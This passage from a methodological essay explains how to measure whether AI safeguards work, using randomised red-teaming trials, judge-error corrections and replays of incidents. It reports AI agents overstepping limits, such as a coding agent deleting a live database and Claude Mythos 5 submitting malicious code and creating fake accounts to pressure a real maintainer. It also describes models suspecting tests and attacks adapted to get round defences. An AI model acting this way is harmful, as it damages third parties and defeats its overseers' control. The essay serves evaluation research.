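The calculations also assume that one attacker's result doesn't depend on which arm another attacker was in. A violation is called interference, and red-teamers are especially prone to it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, describes red-teaming as a team effort in which people borrow and modify each other's prompts. *PromptTrend* (2025), which tracks attacks that people post online, traces 42.9 percent of first sightings to the chat platform Discord. If researchers recruit from one Discord server and split its members between two arms, the members will probably discuss their attacks with people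 in the other arm.

Suppose one of the 15 attackers who beat the filter posts the method, and 20 others in the same arm copy it. Now 35 succeed, and the measured effect of the filter drops from 45 percentage points to 25. Both figures can be correct, because the filter reduces success by 45 points among people who work alone and by 25 among people who share what they find.

To estimate the effect on attackers who work alone, researchers have to keep them apart or give them a reason not to share what they find. In the security contest described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), a bug earned fewer points when several teams reported it, so a team that shared its discoveries stood to lose points. To estimate the effect on a community, researchers should let its members talk to each other and assign several whole communities to each arm. An experiment with one community per arm has only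 two independent observations, however many people belong to each community.

Safeguards can cause interference too. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks, so one attacker's success makes it harder for others to succeed the next day. They suggest testing this kind of patching separately from the other safeguards.

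### Attackers who quit

Researchers must analyse all attackers in the arms they were assigned to, including those who leave early. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose 15 of the 100 attackers in the filter arm succeed and another 40 give up after repeated blocks. If the researchers drop those 40, the success rate rises from 15 percent to 25 percent (15 of 60), and the filter looks worse because it drove attackers away.

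Counting those 40 as failed attacks is reasonable, because they gave up because of the filter. It is less reasonable to count someone who left because their laptop broke as a failed attack. If five people leave for unknown reasons, the researchers can calculate the success rate twice, counting the five first as failed attacks and then as successful ones, and report that between 15 and 20 percent of attacks succeeded.

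Many volunteers never start. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) invited 405 people to its red-teaming programme, and not all of them became active. A randomised trial can avoid most of this loss by assigning people only when they log in to begin. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current reporting standard for randomised medical trials, includes a diagram that accounts for participants at each stage, and a red-teaming trial could use the same one.

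Account bans are awkward to test because they remove attackers from the experiment. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, testers tell an attacker when a ban would have happened and add a penalty to the attacker's recorded time, instead of carrying out the ban. A separate team that tries to get around the identity checks estimates how large the penalty should be.

### Prompts, sessions, attackers or teams

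Researchers can randomise single prompts, working sessions, attackers or whole teams. If the attacks are already written, researchers can randomise each prompt separately, because the result of one can't change the wording of the next.

Switching the filter on and off from prompt to prompt doesn't work when the attacker is a person, because they can use the unfiltered answers to plan their next request. Randomising by session and comparing each attacker's sessions has a similar problem, because the attacker will bring what they learned in one session to the next. It is usually better to keep each attacker in one arm throughout. When attackers cooperate, researchers have to assign whole teams to an arm. In the contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), for example, some contestants built their own tools for sharing prompts within a team.

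If researchers randomly assign attackers, they should measure the share of attackers who succeed, rather than the share of prompts. Suppose that one attacker without the filter succeeds on the second prompt and stops, and another with the filter succeeds on the twentieth. Both got the harmful answer, so the filter prevented nothing, yet the success rate per prompt fell from 50 to 5 percent. Which prompts researchers count matters just as much. In the same contest, 83.2 percent of the prompts that people submitted for scoring succeeded, compared with 7.7 percent of those they tried in the practice area.

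The prompts within one attack are rarely separate trials. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would require a different person to start from scratch.

Even when one attacker's prompts are unconnected attempts at different requests, their results tend to be alike, because skilled attackers succeed often and unskilled ones seldom. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures this. It is the share of the total variation in results that lies between attackers, as opposed to among each attacker's own prompts. If each attacker sends *m* prompts, the variance of the estimated success rate is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

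design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

If there are 10 attackers with 50 prompts each and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 500 prompts therefore carry as much information as 500 / 10.8, or about 46, independent ones. If 30 percent of the 500 prompts succeed, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±13 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent would understate it as ±4.

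Having each attacker send more prompts would barely help, because 10 attackers can't provide more information than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent prompts, however many they send. Recruiting more attackers would help a great deal. With 50 attackers sending 10 prompts each, the total is still 500 prompts, but they are worth about 179 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.2 is not unusually high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 questions. Answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers. The study's comparisons between models were much more precise because all four models answered every question, which cancelled out the differences between questions. For the same reason, researchers with a set of written attacks should run each one in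 both arms.

Developers don't always make clear which unit they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2 percent) produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. We therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

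### When the attack was developed

An experiment can use existing attacks or have people develop new ones. The choice determines the estimand, the quantity the study is designed to estimate.

A fixed attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the safeguard. With fixed attacks, the estimand is the safeguard's effect on a known set of attacks. A developer can use this estimate to check that a new filter catches last month's attacks, but it may be a poor guide to how well the filter will catch new ones.

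A transferred attack is one developed against a different target, such as a model that anyone can download. The estimand is then the effect on attackers who practise elsewhere before attacking the system being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues treat direct and transferred attacks as different conditions, which a study has to specify before anyone can interpret its success rates.

Testers can easily mix direct and transferred attacks by accident. They often develop attacks on an unprotected model, keep the ones that work, and try them on the protected version. The attacks are then direct in one arm and transferred in the other. Because the testers kept only successful attacks, the harm rate without the safeguard is also 100 percent by construction. Some of these attacks will have worked by luck and would fail on a second try even without the safeguard. Unless the testers rerun the attacks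 in both arms, they will credit the safeguard with those failures. Even with reruns, the result won't show what people could do if they worked on the protected model from the beginning.

If the estimand is the safeguard's effect on what attackers achieve once they have had a chance to adapt, attackers have to develop their attacks after assignment, against whichever version they face. The makers of Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model, ran a randomised trial of this kind.

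The comparison is still valid when attackers adapt to the safeguard, even though the attacks in the two arms then differ. Random assignment made the attackers comparable, and whatever they did differently afterwards was a result of the arm they were in. If a filter pushes people towards a method that gets past it, the filter is less effective for that reason, and the experiment should show it. Researchers who discard adapted attacks, or count only first attempts, will usually make the safeguard look better than it is, sometimes by a wide margin.

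Researchers can, however, measure adaptation separately. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with business software, compares a single attempt, three attempts with the same attack, and three attempts in which the attacker revises the attack along the way. The difference between the first two shows the effect of repetition alone, and the difference between the last two shows how much adaptation adds.

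### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, the chance of success in a single try is not worth comparing with the chance of success in 392 tries. Measurement validity means that the observed rates accurately measure those quantities. Standardising the procedure does not guarantee validity, because a judge can make different mistakes on different systems.

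Researchers tested how much the number of tries matters, using 100 harmful requests and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The chance that a single answer counted as a success stayed at about 20 percent, except under the most random settings. The chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it also gave a small chance to requests that previously had almost none, and small chances add up over 49 tries.

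In a second test, they sent 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to the smaller model 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best scored 88 percent on this model with a similar number of tries, and most scored below 60 percent. That comparison gave the plain requests only one try, so much of the methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. The judges weren't identical, however, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

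The number of tries also changes how good a safeguard looks. Suppose a filter reduces the chance of success on each try from 20 to 2 percent, for every request. Over a single try, it prevents 90 percent of successes. Over 50 independent tries, at least one success is almost certain without the filter and has a 64 percent chance with it (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so the filter prevents success in only 36 percent of cases. Either figure is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report the number of tries.

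A well-run randomised trial does much to ensure conceptual coherence, because the researchers set the same budget and definition of success for both arms. It doesn't ensure that the measurements are valid.

### Grading errors that look like an effect

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The rest mostly relied on earlier work or on whatever the automated judge counted as harmful. To see how much this matters, the researchers applied eight automated judges to the same 2,080 answers, from two models under two attacks. One researcher also graded the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack by hand.

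The weaker attack succeeded on 4.2 percent of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3, according to the human grades. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One classifier found Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4 against 1.9 percent), while OpenAI's moderation tool found Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7 against 3.5 percent). Another judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its success rate fell from 4.6 to 1.3 percent when the cutoff for success rose from 3 to 5. Because the human grades come from one person and the success rates were low throughout, the study is better evidence that judges disagree than of which judge is right.

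An automated judge can mistake refusals for harmful answers, which can distort tests of refusal training. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that the human grader considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool is given the answer without the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous out of context. If refusal training leads a model to mention the dangerous subject when it explains a refusal, such a judge could rate the safer model as more harmful.

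The opposite error would make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose 30 percent of attacks actually succeed in both arms. With the safeguard off, the judge detects 90 percent of the successes and wrongly counts 10 percent of the failures as successes. The safeguard does not change what the model reveals, but it adds warnings that mislead the judge, which now detects only 60 percent of the successes and wrongly counts 5 percent of the failures as successes.

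| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Real successes the judge counts | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| Failures the judge counts | 0.1 × 70 = 7 | 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 |
| Measured success rate | 34% | 21.5% |

The safeguard appears to prevent more than a third of successful attacks. This effect is false, and perfectly randomising millions of attackers would not remove it.

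If the judge had the same error rates in both arms, its errors could not produce a difference where none existed. They would scale the true difference by a fixed factor, equal to the share of real successes the judge catches minus the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. With the judge's figures from the first arm, this factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so in the main example a true difference of 45 points would be measured as 36. Understating a real effect is less dangerous than reporting one that doesn't exist.

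Equal errors are unlikely, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers become less accurate on those of other models and defences, and that their accuracy also varies with the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system. In a trial, human experts can re-grade a random sample of answers from each arm, and the researchers can then correct each measured rate:

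true rate = (measured rate − failures wrongly counted) / (successes caught − failures wrongly counted)

where the last three quantities are also rates. For the arm with the safeguard, this gives (0.215 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.3, the true rate. In practice, the experts have to grade enough answers to estimate the error rates well, and when successes are rare they may need to grade hundreds just to find a few.

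### What randomisation does not supply

Randomisation makes the two arms resemble each other, but it doesn't make them resemble the attackers a developer will face. Most of the people invited in *Constitutional Classifiers* had attacked language models before, and some did such work full-time. Clymer and colleagues want a red team that is more competent on average than the novices they are worried about, so that the test errs on the side of caution. This is sensible for judging whether a safeguard is sufficient, since a safeguard will probably stop more novices than experts. But for judging necessity, a test on experts will tend to exaggerate how often the safeguard is needed to stop novices, many of whom would fail without it.

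The requests may be unrepresentative too. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can easily check.

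Randomisation also doesn't ensure that a trial measures harm well. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a published test set. Only one clearly broke the relevant OpenAI policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Another section of the test set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A filter that blocked all of these requests would look highly effective in a randomised trial while preventing almost no harm.

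Finally, the attackers may not be good enough at elicitation. As a positive control, Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. The arm without the safeguard partly serves this purpose. If nobody succeeds there, the trial can't show whether the safeguard works. But success against an unprotected model doesn't show that the attackers know how to get past a filter. Researchers could check this by adding a third arm with an older filter that skilled people are known to have beaten. If the attackers can't beat that one either, their failure against the new filter is weak evidence of how it would fare against better attackers.

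## Replaying the same attack or incident with one thing changed

Researchers can send the same written attack to a model twice, once with the safeguard on and once with it off, and compare the results. A medical trial has to compare different people, because a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Researchers can do something similar with a reported incident by rebuilding the situation and changing one part of it.

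### The paired table

Suppose researchers want to know what refusal training achieves. They run the same 200 written attacks against two versions of a model that differ only in that training.

| | Harm with training | No harm with training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without training | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| No harm without training | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

A two-arm experiment would give only the overall harm rates, 45 percent without the training and 15 percent with it. From these, the researchers could work out that the training stops between 30 and 45 percent of attacks. The paired table shows that it stopped 70 of the 200 attacks, or 35 percent. The training was necessary to stop 70 of the 170 attacks that failed against the trained model (a PN of 0.41) and sufficient to stop 70 of the 90 that succeeded against the untrained model (a PS of 0.78). Ten attacks succeeded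 only against the trained model. If these weren't due to chance, they would refute monotonicity, the assumption that the training never causes an attack to succeed.

An output filter is even easier to test this way. Researchers save one answer from the model and check whether the filter would block it, so the results with and without the filter concern the same answer.

### One refusal is one draw

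To test refusal training, researchers need two answers to each attack, one from the model with the training and one from the model without it, and chance affects both. Suppose each of the 200 attacks succeeds half the time with or without the training. If the researchers run each attack once per version, the training will appear to stop about 50 attacks and help another 50, even though it has no effect. They can check for this by running the version without refusal training twice. If about ten attacks fail the first time and succeed the second, chance is enough to explain the ten "helped" attacks in the table.

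Repeating each attack many times gives its success rate with and without the safeguard. The bounds from the two-arm experiment apply to each attack separately. If an attack succeeds on 90 percent of tries without the safeguard and 5 percent with it, the safeguard stops between 85 and 90 percent of tries. If both rates are 50 percent, the range is 0 to 50 percent. Replay is therefore most informative about attacks that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

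A model that refuses a request once can still have a substantial chance of giving a harmful answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* uses a diagram to illustrate this with a request whose most probable answer is a refusal, but whose other likely answers add up to a 0.28 probability of harm. The paper also measured four open models on 100 harmful requests. None gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

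The researchers then followed at most two likely tokens at each of eight steps, had another model judge each resulting text, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The average probability of harm was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three. Eight tokens cover only the opening of an answer, which may be harmful even if the answer then turns into a refusal. As a check, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model. Prompts with a higher calculated probability of harm tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73.

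If a request has a 21 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, a single replay will show no harm about four times in five, but a set of ten replays will show harm at least once 91 percent of the time. A developer who switches a safeguard off, sees one refusal and concludes that the safeguard is unnecessary may have run too few replays.

### A recorded attacker can't respond

Replay also holds the attacker's actions constant. Researchers can resubmit people's recorded prompts to a different defence, as Gandalf's makers did, but those people might have written different prompts if they had faced that defence.

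Replaying the same prompts with and without a filter can bias the results in either direction. Like other fixed attacks, prompts that people wrote against an unprotected model tend to exaggerate how sufficient the filter is. Prompts that people wrote to get past the filter may understate how necessary it is, because a disguised request may get only a vague answer from the unprotected model when a plain request might have succeeded.

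When researchers replay a recorded conversation, the attacker's messages soon stop making sense because each one responds to the model's previous answer, which may be different in the replay. Researchers can use the recording up to the first point where the safeguard acts, but after that they need a live or simulated attacker.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

Many incidents involve no attacker. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results, can do damage while carrying out an ordinary task. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds such incidents from public reports and tests the causes given in them.

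In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody should have been changing anything. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as an offline project in which running the tests wipes 1,206 live records, and built a matched control in which the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

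Wang and colleagues call the blamed part of the situation the hazard, and estimate its effect as

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

They set five conditions for a valid replication:

| Condition | Requirement | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | An agent can cause the harm when the hazard is present | A deliberately reckless script causes it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No agent can cause the harm in the control | The reckless script causes none there |
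| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally meets the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or its primary sources, with neutral defaults for missing details | Code and the reviewing model compare the build with the report |

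If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect within the replication. The last two determine whether the replication tests the report's claim.

AI agents collected 253 incidents and built 108 replications of 96 of them, at an average cost of $3.28. Ordinary code checked files, accounts and logs to determine whether harm had occurred, which avoids the errors a model makes as a judge.

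Each of five current models ran three times in every condition. Harm occurred in 18 percent of incident sessions for GPT-5.6-luna, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, 31 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rate in the controls was at most 1 percent.

The low rate in the controls is partly by design, because the second condition requires that even a reckless agent can't cause the harm there. The rate at which agents made the mistake when they could is more informative. Two replications had no controls, and in seven others no control passed the check for minimal difference.

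Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89 percent of 108 replications, but this figure includes a second round of testing. The five current models caused the harm at least once in 57 replications. Older or weaker models then caused it in another 23, and it occurred in 16 more after the builders gave the agent more turns, restored details of the product or removed elements that were not in the incident report.

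### A placebo for a warning

Many safeguards for agents consist of extra text, and extra text might change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving the control group a placebo.

Wang and colleagues tested a warning that appeared after every tool output and named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the live database. Their placebo was a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm in at least two of its three earlier sessions.

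| Addition | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of equal length | 83–98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Note with the fact but not the consequence | 58–82% |
| Note with the fact and the consequence | 2.5–62% |

The neutral note made almost no difference, so the content of the warning must explain most of its effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm with the full warning, at 1 of 40 sessions, compared with 58 percent when it was given the fact alone.

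This experiment mainly tests sufficiency, because it starts from situations where harm usually occurs and checks whether the warning prevents it. The warning was close to sufficient for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but far from sufficient for some other models. The experiment makes the warning look more necessary than it is across all 108 replications, because Wang and colleagues chose replications in which the models usually failed. Almost every session without the warning ended in harm in the chosen replications, but across the full set, at least two thirds of each model's sessions ended harmlessly without it.

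Whoever wrote the warning already knew what the hazard was, an advantage that a deployed safeguard might lack. A pointed warning may also make a model suspect a test, and the placebo can't rule this out because a neutral note wouldn't raise the same suspicion.

To find the causes of individual failures, Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step five more times with nothing changed, and five times under each of several edits, such as removing the task's request for the step or adding a warning. An edit counted as removing the harm if it at least halved the harm rate and a neutral note in the same place did not. This tests the necessity of a cause rather than a safeguard, by checking whether the harm would have happened without that cause.

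In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed the harm. In another 14, the model seldom repeated the mistake even with nothing changed, so the original harm was largely due to chance. Changing one thing at a time can miss causes. If a task's wording and an attacker's text would each have led to the harm alone, removing only one of them has no effect, and the same is true of removing one of two redundant safeguards.

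### Defences under which no harm occurred

Wang and colleagues also reran 62 of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the companies' fixes. None of the five models caused any harm under two kinds of defence. One required confirmation from a simulated user, who approved only actions the task asked for. The other tracked where data came from.

These results test whether confirmation is sufficient to prevent harm, and their strength depends on how much harm would have occurred without it. Each model had 27 sessions with confirmation. If GPT-5.6-luna would have caused harm at its overall rate of 18 percent, confirmation prevented about five harmful sessions. Confirmation also seems to have interfered with the work, and an agent that gets less done has fewer opportunities to cause harm. The same model completed 7 of these 27 tasks (26 percent), compared with 94 of 234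 (40 percent) across a wider set without defences.

Some of the defences worked poorly when Wang and colleagues changed the attack to get around them. For checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, the combined harm rate was about 4 percent with the original attacks and 28 percent with the adapted ones, although the adapted attacks covered fewer replications. For data tracking, 3 of 62 sessions with adapted attacks caused harm. Wang and colleagues didn't test confirmation against adapted attacks.

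In one replication, an attacker changes a tool after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which the software checked at every use. This supports both the necessity and the sufficiency of the fingerprint check, at least for this attack, because adding it stopped the harm and removing it would let the harm return.

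### Replaying an incident with the original records

Wang and colleagues had to work from public reports, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed an incident from its own tests, using the full transcript and the model responsible.

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

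During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. In it, they replaced misleading words like "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator replied to its actions. They ran 25 replays for each number of clarifications they tested.

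The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay even with all 16. When the researchers instead asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Telling the model the truth was therefore not a sufficient safeguard. It is harder to say whether the mistaken belief was necessary for the attack. The clarifications changed the model's answers to direct questions, but in some replays it still described the maintainer as simulated while it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. One of its arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although such files are common in projects run by humans.

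Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack worked much better, although the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. The summary in these replays also contained the 16 clarifications, which serve as a rough placebo because they had made no difference on their own. The instruction itself therefore probably caused the fall in attacks. With only 25 replays, the true attack rate under the instruction could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent.

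Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 original runs of this challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The attack rate was 100% in the other replays, but those began after the model had already decided to attack, and preparations counted as continuing the attack. The same clarifications might have worked better at the beginning of the task.

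### From the replay back to the original event

A successful replay shows that a cause can produce the harm, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original incident. Current models wiped the records in the Replit replication, but the original agent may have deleted its data by a different route.

A failed replay is also hard to interpret, because the replay may lack a detail that mattered. The five current models failed to reproduce 51 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. In 11 of these, the report had left out a relevant detail of the product, such as whether it displays images in the agent's replies, and adding the detail reproduced the harm in 8 of them. In 12 replications, no model ever reproduced the harm. Most of the reports on these incidents describe the harmful action but omit the conversation and tool outputs that led to it.

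Filling such gaps takes guesswork, so two reconstructions of the same incident can differ. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rates were almost the same (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33). But the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The average over many replications therefore seems more reliable than the result for any one incident.

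The replay may also use a different model from the original incident, because reports seldom name the exact version and it may no longer be available. Among the five current models, differences between the replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained only 2 percent. This suggests that the choice among current models matters little on average, but the finding doesn't extend to older ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, reproduced a mistaken $441,000 transfer from a digital wallet that none of the five current models repeated.

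Testing a safeguard only on a newer model can be misleading. In AISI's replays, Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 didn't continue the attack in any of its 225 runs. If AISI had tested a safeguard on that model alone, it would have found no harm to prevent and might have concluded that the safeguard had been unnecessary in July.

Newer models may also recognise that they are in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often suspected a simulation. In a separate test with 100 invented scenarios, it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones, whereas a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. Anthropic's later models attacked less than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also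 suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

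## A randomised trial with human attackers

Researchers need live attackers rather than replayed attacks to see how people adapt when a safeguard blocks them. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they built into Gandalf, the online password game. The trial ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users.

The password is a harmless substitute for dangerous information. A player either enters the right word or doesn't, so the trial needed no judge and avoided the grading errors that affect most red-teaming studies.

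### How the trial worked

When a player arrived, the software randomly chose an application, a model and the order of three middle levels. The application was a general chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot restricted to one topic. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. Players kept the same application and model throughout, and had to find the password at each level to reach the next.

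| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| A | None: the model knows the password and has no instruction to protect it |
| B | Weak prompt: brief instructions or examples of how the model should behave |
| C1 | Weak prompt plus a text check: simple code blocks answers that contain the password and messages that break a rule about wording |
| C2 | Weak prompt plus a checker: the same model, in a separate call, reads the message and the answer and decides whether to block |
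| C3 | Strong prompt: longer and more detailed instructions replace the weak prompt |
| D | Text check, checker and strong prompt together |

Everyone started with A and B, played C1, C2 and C3 in a random order, and finished with D. A session was one player's attempt at one level, and it ended when the player entered the password or stopped playing. There were 36,286 sessions.

On 23 October, the researchers changed the odds of each assignment to fill gaps in the data. The summariser had been as likely as the general chatbot and became 2.5 times as likely. GPT-3.5 went from the most common model to the least common. Because both sets of odds changed at once, application and model were correlated in the combined data. If half the players arrived before the change, about 48 percent of those with the general chatbot would have had GPT-3.5, but only 40 percent of those with the summariser. A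 fair comparison of applications therefore has to hold the model fixed. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the restricted one and 1.28 against the summariser. The summariser was also the hardest application with the other two models.

### How often players failed

The attacker failure rate is the share of sessions that ended without the password. Pfister and colleagues report it for every combination, shown here in percent:

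| Application and model | A | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GPT-3.5 | 10 | 21 | 52 | 15 | 82 | 81 |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 38 | 66 | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| General, GPT-4 | 11 | 20 | 43 | 39 | 93 | 78 |
| Summariser, GPT-3.5 | 10 | 68 | 64 | 43 | 80 | 58 |
| Summariser, GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 81 | 55 | 88 | 92 | 83 |
| Summariser, GPT-4 | 13 | 53 | 57 | 82 | 99 | 75 |
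| One topic, GPT-3.5 | 13 | 34 | 48 | 34 | 58 | 78 |
| One topic, GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 73 | 41 | 75 | 63 | 80 |
| One topic, GPT-4 | 14 | 52 | 44 | 51 | 91 | 88 |

The strong prompt (C3) had the highest failure rate of the three middle defences in eight of the nine rows. The checker (C2) did badly with GPT-3.5, perhaps because a trick that works on the model as a chatbot tends to work on it as a checker too.

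Players who succeeded also needed more prompts at the later levels. Against the general chatbot with GPT-4, they averaged 1.4 prompts at A, 4.7 at B, 16.4 at C1, 13.9 at C2, 33.9 at C3 and 86.6 at D. These averages exclude everyone who gave up, so they understate the effort needed at the harder levels.

Pfister and colleagues report that, of the players who reached the combined defence (D), only 2.9 percent beat it with the general chatbot, 6.3 percent with the summariser and 6.4 percent with the restricted chatbot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, which shows that 22 percent of sessions against the general chatbot with GPT-4 succeeded. The lower figures equal the number of players who solved D divided by the number who solved all three middle levels, so the denominator may include people who reached D and left without trying it. The table includes only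 those who tried. Either way, at most 1 percent of players in any application beat D, or no more than about 150 people in total.

### Who reached each level

In six of the nine rows, the failure rate is lower at level D than at C3, even though D includes the strong prompt and so should be at least as hard for any given player. With the summariser and GPT-4, the rate drops from 99 to 75 percent. This is probably because everyone who reached D had already beaten the strong prompt.

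The same selection affects the middle levels. C1 adds a check to the weak prompt, yet for the restricted chatbot with GPT-4o-mini, the players' failure rate falls from 73 percent at B to 41 percent at C1. The rate falls because the weakest players have already left, and almost certainly not because the check made the password easier to get.

Pfister and colleagues point out that the failure rates at the middle levels measure the security that each defence adds to the weak prompt. Everyone at C1 had just beaten the weak prompt alone, so the failure rate there is roughly the probability of sufficiency (PS) for the text check. For the general chatbot with GPT-4, the check stopped about 43 percent of the people who could beat the weak prompt. This estimate assumes that someone who beat the weak prompt once could do it again, which the researchers could have tested by sending some players to a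 second level with only the weak prompt.

The trial is much less informative about necessity. Since everyone at C1 had already beaten the weak prompt, the check appears to have been necessary for nearly every failure there. It would be necessary for a smaller share of failures among attackers in general, because many of them would never have beaten the weak prompt. With the summariser and GPT-4o-mini, 81 of every 100 players who tried B failed. If all 100 had faced C1 instead, those 81 would presumably have failed there too, and the check would have stopped about 10 of the other 19. It would therefore have been necessary for about 10 of 91 failures, a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.11. The same calculation gives a higher PN of about 0.63 for the general chatbot with GPT-4, because far more people could beat the weak prompt there.

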